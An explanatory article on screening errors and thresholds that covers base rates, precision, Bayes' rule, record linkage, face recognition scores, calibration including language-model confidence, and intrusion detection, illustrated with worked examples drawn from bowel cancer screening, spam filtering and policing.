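# False positives, false negatives and the choice of threshold in screening systems

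## What a screening system does and the two ways it can be wrong

A screening system examines many cases, most of them harmless, to pick out a few for action or closer study. Banks screen card payments for fraud, email providers screen messages for spam, and health services screen people without symptoms for early cancer. Some police forces compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and some AI companies scan chatbot conversations for signs that a user is planning violence. Targets are the cases the system exists to find, such as a fraudulent payment, an early tumour or a person on the watchlist.

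Most screening systems give each case a score, which is higher the more the case resembles a target, and flag every case that scores at or above a threshold. Nobody has yet checked whether a flagged case is really a target. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both emails go to the spam folder, but raising it to 0.95 means only the first does.

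Google's filter produces a probability, but a score can be any measurement that tends to be higher in targets. In England's bowel cancer screening, people aged 50 to 74 post a stool sample to a laboratory every two years, and the score is the amount of blood in the sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram. England has been referring people for further tests above a level of 120. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), it is now lowering the threshold to 80, in a rollout that should finish by March 2028. Scotland has always used 80. A person whose sample measures 100 is therefore referred in Scotland, but not in the parts of England that still use 120. People choose the threshold, and the laboratory result alone is not enough to determine which choice is right.

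### Four outcomes and four rates

A case is either a target or not, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. In a spam filter, a true positive is a spam message in the spam folder, and a true negative is a legitimate message in the inbox. The two errors are the false positive, a legitimate message in the spam folder, and the false negative, a spam message in the inbox.

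Suppose a system screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are targets. At a low threshold, it flags 90 of the targets and 5% of the other 9,900 people. At a higher threshold, it flags 60 of the targets and 1% of the others.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (targets flagged) | 90 | 60 |
| False negatives (targets missed) | 10 | 40 |
| False positives (innocent people flagged) | 495 | 99 |
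| True negatives (innocent people left alone) | 9,405 | 9,801 |
| All flags | 585 | 159 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Precision | 15% | 38% |

The base rate is the share of targets among everyone screened, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. It belongs to the population, and moving the threshold does nothing to it. The other three rates depend on the threshold. Writing TP, FP, TN and FN for the counts of the four outcomes, they are:

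- true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of targets that the system flags;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that it flags;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.

Different fields use different names for these measures. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses "recall" for the true positive rate, which doctors call "sensitivity". Medical papers usually report "specificity", which is one minus the false positive rate, and use "positive predictive value" for precision.

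### Moving the threshold and improving the score

Screening errors occur because the scores of targets and non-targets overlap. Targets score higher on average, but some non-targets look suspicious and some targets look ordinary. On a graph with a curve for each group's scores, the targets' curve sits further to the right, and the threshold is a vertical line. The false positive rate is the share of the area under the non-targets' curve that lies to the right of the line, and the share of targets missed is the share of the area under the targets' curve that lies to the left.

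Sliding the line to the left shrinks the share missed and enlarges the false positive rate. Sliding it to the right does the reverse. Only the cases whose scores lie between the old line and the new one change their treatment. In the worked example, going from the high threshold to the low one brings in 426 more people, of whom 30 are targets and 396 are innocent. Within the overlap, no position of the line removes both errors. (If the curves did not overlap at all, a line in the gap between them would make no mistakes, and nobody would have to agonise over where to put it.)

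About 7% of the 426 newly flagged people are targets, compared with 38% of those above the high threshold. This is the usual pattern with any reasonable score, since lower scores mean weaker evidence.

Real tests behave the same way. *Faecal immunochemical test is superior to symptoms in predicting pathology* gives results for the stool test in patients whom doctors had already referred with symptoms of possible bowel cancer. At three thresholds, the test performed as follows in finding cancer:

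| Threshold (µg/g) | Patients flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.2% | 97.0% | 35.1% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 19.0% | 90.9% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
| 150 | 7.6% | 70.8% | 5.4% | 31.1% |

A doctor who wants to miss almost no cancers can use the lowest threshold, but the test then also flags more than a third of the patients without cancer. At the highest threshold, false positives fall by more than four-fifths, but the test misses 29% of the cancers.

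Whyte and Sun (2025), in *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test*, estimated the yearly effect of lowering the English screening programme's threshold from 120 to 80. Positive tests would rise from 102,551 to 139,566, and cancers found from 6,292 to 6,955. That is 37,015 extra flags for 663 extra cancers, or about 56 flags for each one. The lower threshold should also find 2,017 more high-risk polyps, growths that doctors can remove before they turn into cancer. If those count as targets too, roughly one extra flag in 14 finds a target. The number of false positives therefore depends partly on what the system's designers count as a target.

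A lower threshold surely finds more cancers, but in this estimate the number of extra cancers is much less certain than the extra workload. Whyte and Sun took the number of positive tests from nearly 4.9 million kits that the programme processed in 2023. The programme does not follow up people below its threshold, so Whyte and Sun estimated the extra cancers from an earlier pilot study, in which the test would have caught about 38 cancers at a threshold of 120 and 42 at 80. They interpolated both figures from neighbouring thresholds, then scaled the difference of four up to England to get 663 extra cancers. NHS England's *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) announced the change with similar figures, around 600 more cancers a year and 35% more screening colonoscopies.

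Better evidence pushes the two curves apart, which moving the threshold cannot do. If a new score in the worked example caught 90 targets while flagging only 1% of the innocent, it would miss as few targets as the low threshold and flag as few innocent people as the high one. Precision would rise to 48%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of this kind from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with AI support. The AI sorted the scans into those needing one reader and those needing two, and it helped the readers to spot cancers. The true positive rate was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Lowering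 the threshold on the old evidence would normally have raised the false positive rate too. The margins of error (76.4 to 84.2% with AI, 68.9 to 78.3% without) are wide enough that the true gain could be much smaller than seven points.

The picture of two overlapping curves comes from signal detection theory, which a group at the University of Michigan developed in the 1950s. As Acoustics Today (2015) recounts, one problem behind the work was that radar and sonar operators had to pick weak signals out of noisy clutter. An operator who reports every flicker will miss few aircraft and raise many false alarms, and that record alone does not reveal whether the operator has sharp eyes or a low threshold. The theory separates the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the underlying idea, that a perception is a noisy measurement, back to the psychologist Gustav Fechner in 1860. It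 illustrates the separation with a memory test, in which people look at a mix of faces they have studied and faces they have not. One person recognises 84% of the studied faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% and wrongly claims 50%. The first gets 84% of all answers right and the second only 74%, so the first seems to have the better memory. But if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the distance between them is

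d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For both people it comes to about 2. Their memories are equally good, and the second simply says "yes" on weaker evidence.

If one screening system catches more targets than another, its score may separate targets from non-targets better, or its threshold may only be lower. The true positive rate alone cannot distinguish the two. The standard way to tell is to compare the systems' ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

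### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is close to useless as a measure of performance when targets are rare. In the worked example, the low threshold gives an accuracy of 95% and the high threshold 98.6%. A system that flags nobody is more accurate than either, at 99%, because it is right about all 9,900 innocent people and wrong only about the 100 targets. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general rule that always answering "no" has an accuracy of one minus the base rate, which rises as targets become rarer.

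People have been making this mistake, and pointing it out, since at least 1884. That year J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into a single table: 28 tornado forecasts that came true, 72 that did not, 23 occasions when a tornado arrived without a forecast, and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. Finley's forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by always forecasting "no tornado". Finley's forecasts still had value, because they caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, when chance alone would have caught about two.

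The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fix in the same year: subtract the false positive rate from the true positive rate. Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. A related measure, balanced accuracy, averages the true positive rate and the specificity. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing language models to grade the outputs of other models, partly because safety evaluations often contain few examples of one class, so a grader can reach high accuracy by always giving the more common answer.

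For a system in use, though, balanced accuracy has its own weakness. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early cancer in the gullet, warns that even a low false positive rate can produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when targets are rare, and that balanced accuracy does not show this. In the worked example, balanced accuracy is 92.5% at the low threshold and 79.5% at the high one, yet 495 of the 585 flags at the low threshold are wrong. The low threshold may still be the right choice if a missed target is a disaster and a false alarm does little harm. But balanced accuracy contains no information about how much harm each error does, so anyone choosing a threshold needs to see the two kinds of error separately.

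### Out of the innocent or out of the flagged

Those 495 wrong flags give two very different percentages, depending on what they are divided by. They are 5% of the 9,900 innocent people, which is the false positive rate, and 85% of the 585 flags, which is one minus precision. Confusing the two is the most common mistake in the subject. Someone who hears that a system has a false positive rate of 5% will easily conclude that a person it flags is 95% likely to be a target, but in this example the probability is 15%. The gap is wide because innocent people vastly outnumber targets, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them can produce far more false positives than true positives.

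Finley's tornado forecasts show the same difference. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* notes that 72 of them, or 72%, were false alarms. Those false alarms were only 2.6% of the 2,752 occasions on which no tornado occurred, so critics and admirers could both have cited accurate figures.

The vocabulary is also inconsistent. In the psychology of memory and perception, "false alarm rate" means the false positive rate, which is the share of cases with nothing to detect that are flagged anyway. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) used the same phrase for the share of weather warnings that turned out wrong, which was 76% for American tornado warnings in 2003. They later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), because by their field's accepted definitions they should have written "ratio". Of 26 articles using the terms in the American Meteorological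 Society's journals between 2001 and 2007, 10 used them inconsistently with those definitions. In the correction, Barnes and colleagues ask authors to state how they calculate such figures. The difference can be large. If a system catches 90 targets and its makers report "5% false positives", they may mean 5% of the 9,900 innocent people, which is 495 people, or 5% of the flags, which is about five.

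## Turning evidence into a match probability

A score that only ranks cases is enough to draw an ROC curve, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent, or that a passer-by is the person on a police watchlist. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives a way to calculate these probabilities from evidence. Some classifiers apply the rule directly, and many others end in the same kind of calculation.

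### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

Write T for "this case is a target", N for "it is not" and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility once the evidence is in:

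P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(E), which is usually the hardest part to work out, and leaves

P(T | E) / P(N | E) = [P(T) / P(N)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | N)],

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is for a target than for a non-target. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however suspicious it looks.

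A flag is itself evidence. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the system flagged 90% of targets and 5% of everyone else at the low threshold, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. The prior odds were 1 to 99, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 99, or a probability of 15%, which is the same as the precision in the table.

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio. Programmers usually take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. With base-2 logarithms, each extra point doubles the odds, and a negative number lowers the odds that the case is a target.

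### A word filter

A naive Bayes spam filter gets its likelihood ratios by counting. It takes messages that people have already sorted and works out how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose that 20% of mail is spam and that a new message contains three words for which the filter has counts:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Likelihood ratio | Log (base 2) |
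|---|---|---|---|---|
| winner | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | +5.64 |
| free | 20% | 4% | 5 | +2.32 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | −3.32 |

Prior odds of 1 to 4 are worth −2 points. Adding the three words brings the total to 2.64, which is odds of 6.25 to 1 and a probability of 86%. Without the word "meeting" it would have been 98%. (A word that has never appeared in legitimate mail would have an infinite ratio and would settle the matter alone, so designers add a small number to every count.)

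### Matching two records

The same arithmetic applies to deciding whether two records, such as a watchlist entry and an airline booking, describe the same person. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's record-linkage software, describes the method's three inputs. The first is the prior probability that two records match. The second, m, is the probability of seeing a given agreement if the records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because of problems such as typing errors and changed names. The third, u, is the probability of the same agreement if they belong to different people, so it measures coincidence. The likelihood ratio for that agreement is m/u.

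Agreement on some fields is much stronger evidence of a match than agreement on others. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time, so agreement on sex can at most double the odds of a match. Birth dates spread over about 30 years take some 10,000 values, so two strangers share a birth date about 0.01% of the time.

Suppose an agency looks for one person in a register of 10 million people and finds a record with the same birth date and surname. Suppose also that birth dates agree in 95% of true matches and 0.01% of false ones, a ratio of 0.95/0.0001 = 9,500, and that surnames agree in 90% and 0.1%, a ratio of 900. Together they multiply the odds by 8.55 million. The prior odds were only 1 in 10 million, so even this much evidence leaves posterior odds of 0.855 to 1, or a match probability of about 46%. In base-2 logarithms, the birth date adds 13.21 and the surname adds 9.81 to a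 prior of −23.25, which leaves −0.23.

Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. Among 10 million other people, an average of 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.001 = 1 will share both details by chance. The right record shares both with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. On average, then, there are 0.855 true matches for every coincidental one.

Comparing one more field can largely settle whether a match is true. If forenames agree in 90% of true matches and 1% of false ones, an agreeing forename raises the probability of a true match from 46% to 99%, and a different forename lowers it to 8%.

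The prior matters just as much when some of the evidence conflicts. In an example from Splink, two records agree on forename, surname and email address but not on birth date or city. The weights for the five fields add up to about +16.1. The example's prior is −6.67, roughly 1 in 100, which gives a match probability of 99.9%. With a prior of 1 in 10 million, the same evidence would give 0.7%.

Some software leaves the prior out. MDMbox, a tool for matching health records, adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 as if the prior odds were even. Its makers, Health Samurai, warn in *Mathematical details* that users should treat the result as a ranking score, not a measured probability. The warning is justified, because a match on the birth date and surname above would score 0.9999999 even though it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

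### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within each group. Among pairs of different people, for instance, sharing a surname must not make sharing an address any more likely. This is a key assumption of the method, according to Splink. It often fails because family members tend to share both a surname and an address.

Suppose the agency also finds that the postcode agrees, which happens in 80% of true matches and for one pair of strangers in 10,000. The ratio is 8,000, and multiplying it in takes the match probability from 46% to 99.99%. But the only rival explanation left is another person with the same birth date and surname, and some of those are twins. If one in 20 of them lives at the same address as the person the agency wants, and the odd stranger in the same postcode is rare enough to ignore, the ratio that applies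 is 0.8/0.05 = 16. The probability is then 93%. Put generally, the second likelihood ratio has to be

P(E₂ | T, E₁) / P(E₂ | N, E₁),

which compares targets and non-targets that already share the first piece of evidence.

Spam filters make the same mistake with words. If "wire" and "transfer" always appear together and each has a ratio of 10, the pair should also have a ratio of 10, but naive Bayes multiplies the two and gets 100. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the filter then puts the probability of spam at 96% when it should be 71%. Real messages contain many such groups of words. Elkan noted in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that the probabilities from naive Bayes are usually too close to 0 or 1, though it tends to rank cases in the right order.

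Logistic regression deals with part of the problem. It also adds up weights to get log odds:

log odds = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where each x is a feature of the case, such as whether a word is present. The difference is in how it finds the weights. Naive Bayes works out each one separately, while logistic regression adjusts them all together until the known outcomes in the training data are as probable as possible. Two words that always appear together then share one word's worth of evidence between them. The constant w₀ absorbs the base rate of the training data, which causes trouble if that base rate is artificial. Most neural networks that sort cases into two classes finish with the same step, adding up weighted features into log odds and converting the total into a number between 0 and 1. Being between 0 and 1 does not make the number a correct probability.

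### Why a face score of 0.64 is not a 64% chance

Face recognition scores are even further from probabilities. Noyes and Moreton explain in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, that the software turns each face into a representation and computes how similar two representations are, and that the operator usually sets the cutoff. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines an alert as a similarity score above a configurable threshold. The comparison does not account for how likely the wanted person was to walk past, so the score cannot be the probability of a match.

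The scales themselves are arbitrary. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has tested three vendors' software on faces from the same data set, which it collected in 2022:

- Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested software from NEC that the police in London and South Wales use. At its default threshold of 0.6, it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist, and it would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images.
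- The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found nearly the same error rates at a threshold of 55: 89%, and one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000.
- The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used still photographs, which are easier than live video. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 separated true matches from false ones perfectly.

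A score of 0.64 is easy to misread as a percentage only because NEC's scale runs from 0 to 1. Nobody would misread a score of 3,500 that way. A UK Parliament post, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, added to the confusion by calling the 0.6 setting an "accuracy threshold".

A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the match is correct. If it did, about a third of the matches with that score would be wrong. In Mansfield's live test, people who were not on the watchlist walked past the cameras about 4,000 times without setting off an alert at 0.64 or above, even with 178,000 images to match against. In the searches with still photographs, however, one pair of different people scored 0.653, and a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8, which is normal for two pictures of one person. Some true matches scored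 only 0.55 to 0.64, mostly because of reflections in people's glasses.

Test results like these allow a rough conversion from score to probability. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.60 raised the true positive rate from 82% to 85% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.25%. So about 3% of passes by people on the watchlist scored between the two thresholds, against 0.2% of passes by others. With a watchlist of 10,000 instead of 178,000, the 0.2% should shrink to about 0.011%, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 270 for a score of about 0.61. The chance of a true match at that score is then 21% if one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, and about 3% if one in 10,000 is. The ratio is uncertain because it rests on only eight false alerts from a handful of people. More testing could make it more precise, but the chance of a match would still depend on the share of passers-by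 who are on the watchlist.

Misreading a score can contribute to a wrongful arrest. Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit alleges that the investigating officer treated a face recognition result as a near-certain identification. It points out that a 93% score does not mean a 93% probability, and that if the real suspect is not in the database, every candidate on the list is wrong. If a search returns three different people with scores of 93%, 92% and 91%, the scores cannot be probabilities, because at most one of the three is the suspect and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's shared face database insists that its results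 "are never 'matches'", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*.

The lawsuit also describes overlapping evidence. Police put Dillon's photograph in a line-up, and a witness picked him. But the software had selected him because he resembled the man on the footage, so a witness was likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty. The likelihood ratio of that identification was therefore much closer to 1 than it would have been if police had found him some other way.

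### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that one in ten of all the cases given a probability of 10% turns out to be a target. Calibration can only be judged over many cases, because a single payment that was given 10% and turned out to be fraudulent is consistent with both good and bad calibration.

Analysts usually check a model's calibration with a reliability diagram. They group cases with known outcomes by the model's predicted probability and plot one point per group, with the average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the share that were targets on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. If a model gives 100 payments a fraud probability of about 90% and 60 of them are fraudulent, their point is about 30 percentage points below the diagonal. An overconfident model typically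 has points below the diagonal on the right, where it overstates the probability of a target, and above it on the left, where it understates that probability.

The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Like accuracy, it can make a useless model look good when targets are rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a fraud probability of zero has an error of only 0.001. The groups near the threshold matter most for screening, but they hold few cases and hardly affect the average.

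A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares a naive Bayes model with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. Naive Bayes ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the tree. But its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.33, worse than the tree's 0.24 and the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

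Which of the two models is better depends on how the user sets the threshold. Averaged over a range of costs for the two errors, naive Bayes had a lower loss than the tree (0.188 against 0.248) when the threshold was set by the share of cases to flag, because this method uses only the ranking. The tree had the lower loss (0.231 against 0.328) when the user treated the scores as probabilities. Calibration is therefore essential for deriving a threshold from the costs of the two errors, an assumption that Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* states explicitly for card fraud.

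### Repairing the probabilities

The usual way to fix a badly calibrated model is to learn a correction from labelled cases it was not trained on and apply it to every new score. This does not require retraining the model. Three corrections are in common use.

Platt scaling, originally developed for an older type of classifier called the support vector machine, fits a small logistic regression to the scores. The corrected log odds are a × score + b, where a stretches or squeezes the scale and b shifts it. If the model already gives probabilities, the score is usually their log odds.

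Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a step function that never decreases to the outcomes, merging neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scoring one contains a smaller share of targets. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it needs more data, and every case on the same step gets the same probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T. With T = 2, odds of 49 to 1 become 7 to 1, so 98% becomes 87.5%, and 2% becomes 12.5%. Researchers proposed it for neural networks, which are typically overconfident, according to *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026). But no value of T can move a probability across 50%. If a fraud model gives 60% to payments of which only 5% are fraudulent, temperature scaling cannot bring that figure below 50%. Platt scaling can bring it lower because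 it also shifts the log odds by b.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) had eleven small open-weight language models answer multiple-choice questions and state how confident they were, so the probability being calibrated was that of a correct answer. Typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for accurate and inaccurate models alike. Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of a set of science questions right and had a calibration error of 0.687. With 200 questions to learn from, temperature scaling reduced that error to 0.262, Platt scaling to 0.030 and isotonic regression to 0.028.

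Platt scaling had the lower error in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, temperature scaling did slightly better in six, and one was a tie. All the large failures were with temperature scaling. In eight combinations, the best temperature was at the edge of the range that Shen searched, because the model was right less than half the time while its stated confidence stayed above 50%. These models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so their degree of overconfidence is a poor guide to that of the leading models. The limit on temperature scaling follows from its algebra and applies to any model.

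Two other papers support this conclusion. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling and isotonic regression gave similar results, while switching to temperature scaling raised the calibration error by up to 0.19. How well a correction works can also depend on the kind of case. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, after isotonic regression, three language models had errors below 0.02 on simple maths problems but between 0.05 and 0.18 on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

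A correction also may not carry over to new material. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) found that corrections learned on one part of a data set worked on the rest. But in Shen's study, the best temperature for one model was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions designed around common misconceptions. So a bank that calibrates its fraud model on card payments in shops should not expect the calibration to be accurate for online payments.

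Calibration also barely changes the ranking of cases. Platt scaling (as long as a is positive) and temperature scaling keep every case in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change, and isotonic regression only adds ties. In Shen's study, Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly and had a calibration error of about 0.05 after Platt scaling, but its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, a weather forecaster who gives the long-run chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

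### Training data with an artificial base rate

Screening models often have a predictable calibration error, for which there is a formula. Because targets are rare, developers often build a training set with far more of them than occur in reality, commonly half targets and half non-targets. A model trained on an even split learns prior odds of 1 to 1, so its probabilities are right only if half of the cases it screens are targets.

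Elkan worked out the correction. If p is the model's probability, b the base rate in the training data and b′ the real base rate, the corrected probability is

p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

In odds form, it amounts to taking out the old prior and putting in the new one:

corrected odds = model's odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)].

Suppose a model was trained on payments, half of them fraudulent, but the real rate of fraud is 1 in 1,000. If the model gives a payment a 90% probability of fraud, that is odds of 9 to 1. The odds of fraud were 1 to 1 in the training data but are really 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The model would have to give a payment a 99.9% probability for it to be as likely fraudulent as not.

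The correction subtracts the same amount from every case's log odds, as Platt scaling does with a shift b and no stretch. The ranking stays the same, so a threshold set to flag the top 1% of cases would flag the same ones before and after. Skipping the correction does harm when somebody reads the 90% as a probability, or sets the threshold at 50% because that seems neutral.

The formula is valid only if the targets in training resemble the targets in use, the non-targets do too, and only the mix between them changes. Discarding legitimate payments at random meets this condition, but collecting only the most blatant frauds breaks it, as does training on last year's frauds if criminals have since changed their methods. The model's probabilities must also be correct for the training mix. If the model gave 90% when it should have given 70%, the corrected figure is about 0.2% instead of 0.9%.

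Elkan doubted that rebalancing achieves much, because it has little effect on what naive Bayes and decision trees learn. For those methods, Elkan recommended training on the data without rebalancing and adjusting the decision afterwards. Both approaches require an estimate of the real base rate, which for rare targets is often little better than a guess. If the true rate of fraud could be anywhere between 1 in 500 and 1 in 5,000, the model's 90% could correspond to a real probability anywhere from 1.8% down to 0.2%.

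## How many of the flagged will be innocent

If a system's probabilities are calibrated, their average over the flagged cases is the precision. Many systems don't produce calibrated probabilities, but estimates of the base rate, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are enough to calculate the precision, even for a system that hasn't been built yet.

### A test to run first

Suppose a system screens N people. Write b for the base rate, t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. There are Nb targets, of whom the system flags Nbt, and N(1 − b) other people, of whom it flags N(1 − b)f. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

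precision = bt / [bt + (1 − b)f].

Half the flags are right when the two terms in the bottom line are equal. So most of the flagged are innocent whenever

f × number of non-targets > t × number of targets.

This is worth checking before anything else about a proposed system, because it takes a minute and rough figures often settle it.

If a system screens a million people, of whom 100 are targets, and it catches 99% of the targets and flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 99 targets and 9,999 innocent people. Just under 1% of its flags will be right. For half of them to be right, the false flags would have to fall to 99, which is a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. For nine in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about 1 in 91,000. Catching more targets hardly helps, since catching all 100 would only raise the share of correct flags from 0.98% to 0.99%. Halving the false positive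 rate improves the odds that a flag is right as much as doubling the share of targets caught, but that share cannot exceed 100%, while the false positive rate can keep falling.

The base rate is often a guess, but even a rough guess may be enough to show that most flags would be wrong. If the million people included anywhere from 20 to 500 targets, the precision would be between 0.2% and 4.7%.

When targets are rare, a false positive rate clearly above the base rate means that most flags are wrong, however many targets the system catches. Even if the makers publish no error rates, precision can be capped by comparing the number of flags with the number of targets. If a system produces 10,000 flags and there are at most 100 targets, its precision is at most 1%.

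N has dropped out of the formula, so a wide net does not catch mostly innocent people merely because it is wide. Screening ten million people with 1,000 targets among them gives the same precision as screening one million with 100. What matters is how the false positive rate compares with the base rate, as in these figures for a system that catches 99% of targets:

| Base rate | Precision if f is 1% | Precision if f is 0.01% |
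|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

Screening more people lowers a system's precision if the people added are less likely to be targets. If the system above expanded from one million people to ten million and the extra nine million included only ten targets, its precision would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

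A system's true and false positive rates determine how common its targets must be for most alerts to be right. The NEC face recognition software has a true positive rate of 89% and a false positive rate of about 1 in 6,000, so most of its alerts are right if more than about one passer-by in 5,300 is on the watchlist.

A system with low precision can still be useful. In the example of a million people, a flag raises the chance that someone is a target from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, and the 989,902 people without a flag include just one target. That may be a good result if a flag leads to a quick paperwork check, but a terrible one if it leads to an arrest.

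### Two intrusions a day

Computer security researchers encountered this problem early. An intrusion detection system searches computers' activity records for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked out how low the system's false positive rate would have to be.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. Each day the site produced a million records and suffered two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. So about 20 records in a million belonged to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The figure of ten came from an earlier study of intrusion traces, but two intrusions a day was a reasonable guess, because real figures were hard to find.

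Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The formula then gives:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the system catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, at most two of every 102 alarms would be real. One person could perhaps look into the 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that people would stop caring when the alarm went off. This was a judgement, since nobody had run experiments on security staff. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even when half of its warnings are real.

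Axelsson therefore set a requirement of catching 70% of intrusions at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and in 1999 doubted that any detector could meet it. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real. But the best detectors came close to the requirement, including the top performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. That evaluation used simulated traffic, which Axelsson suspected varied too little to trigger the false alarms that a real network would. Axelsson concluded that proving detectors cannot meet the requirement would take as much work as proving they can.

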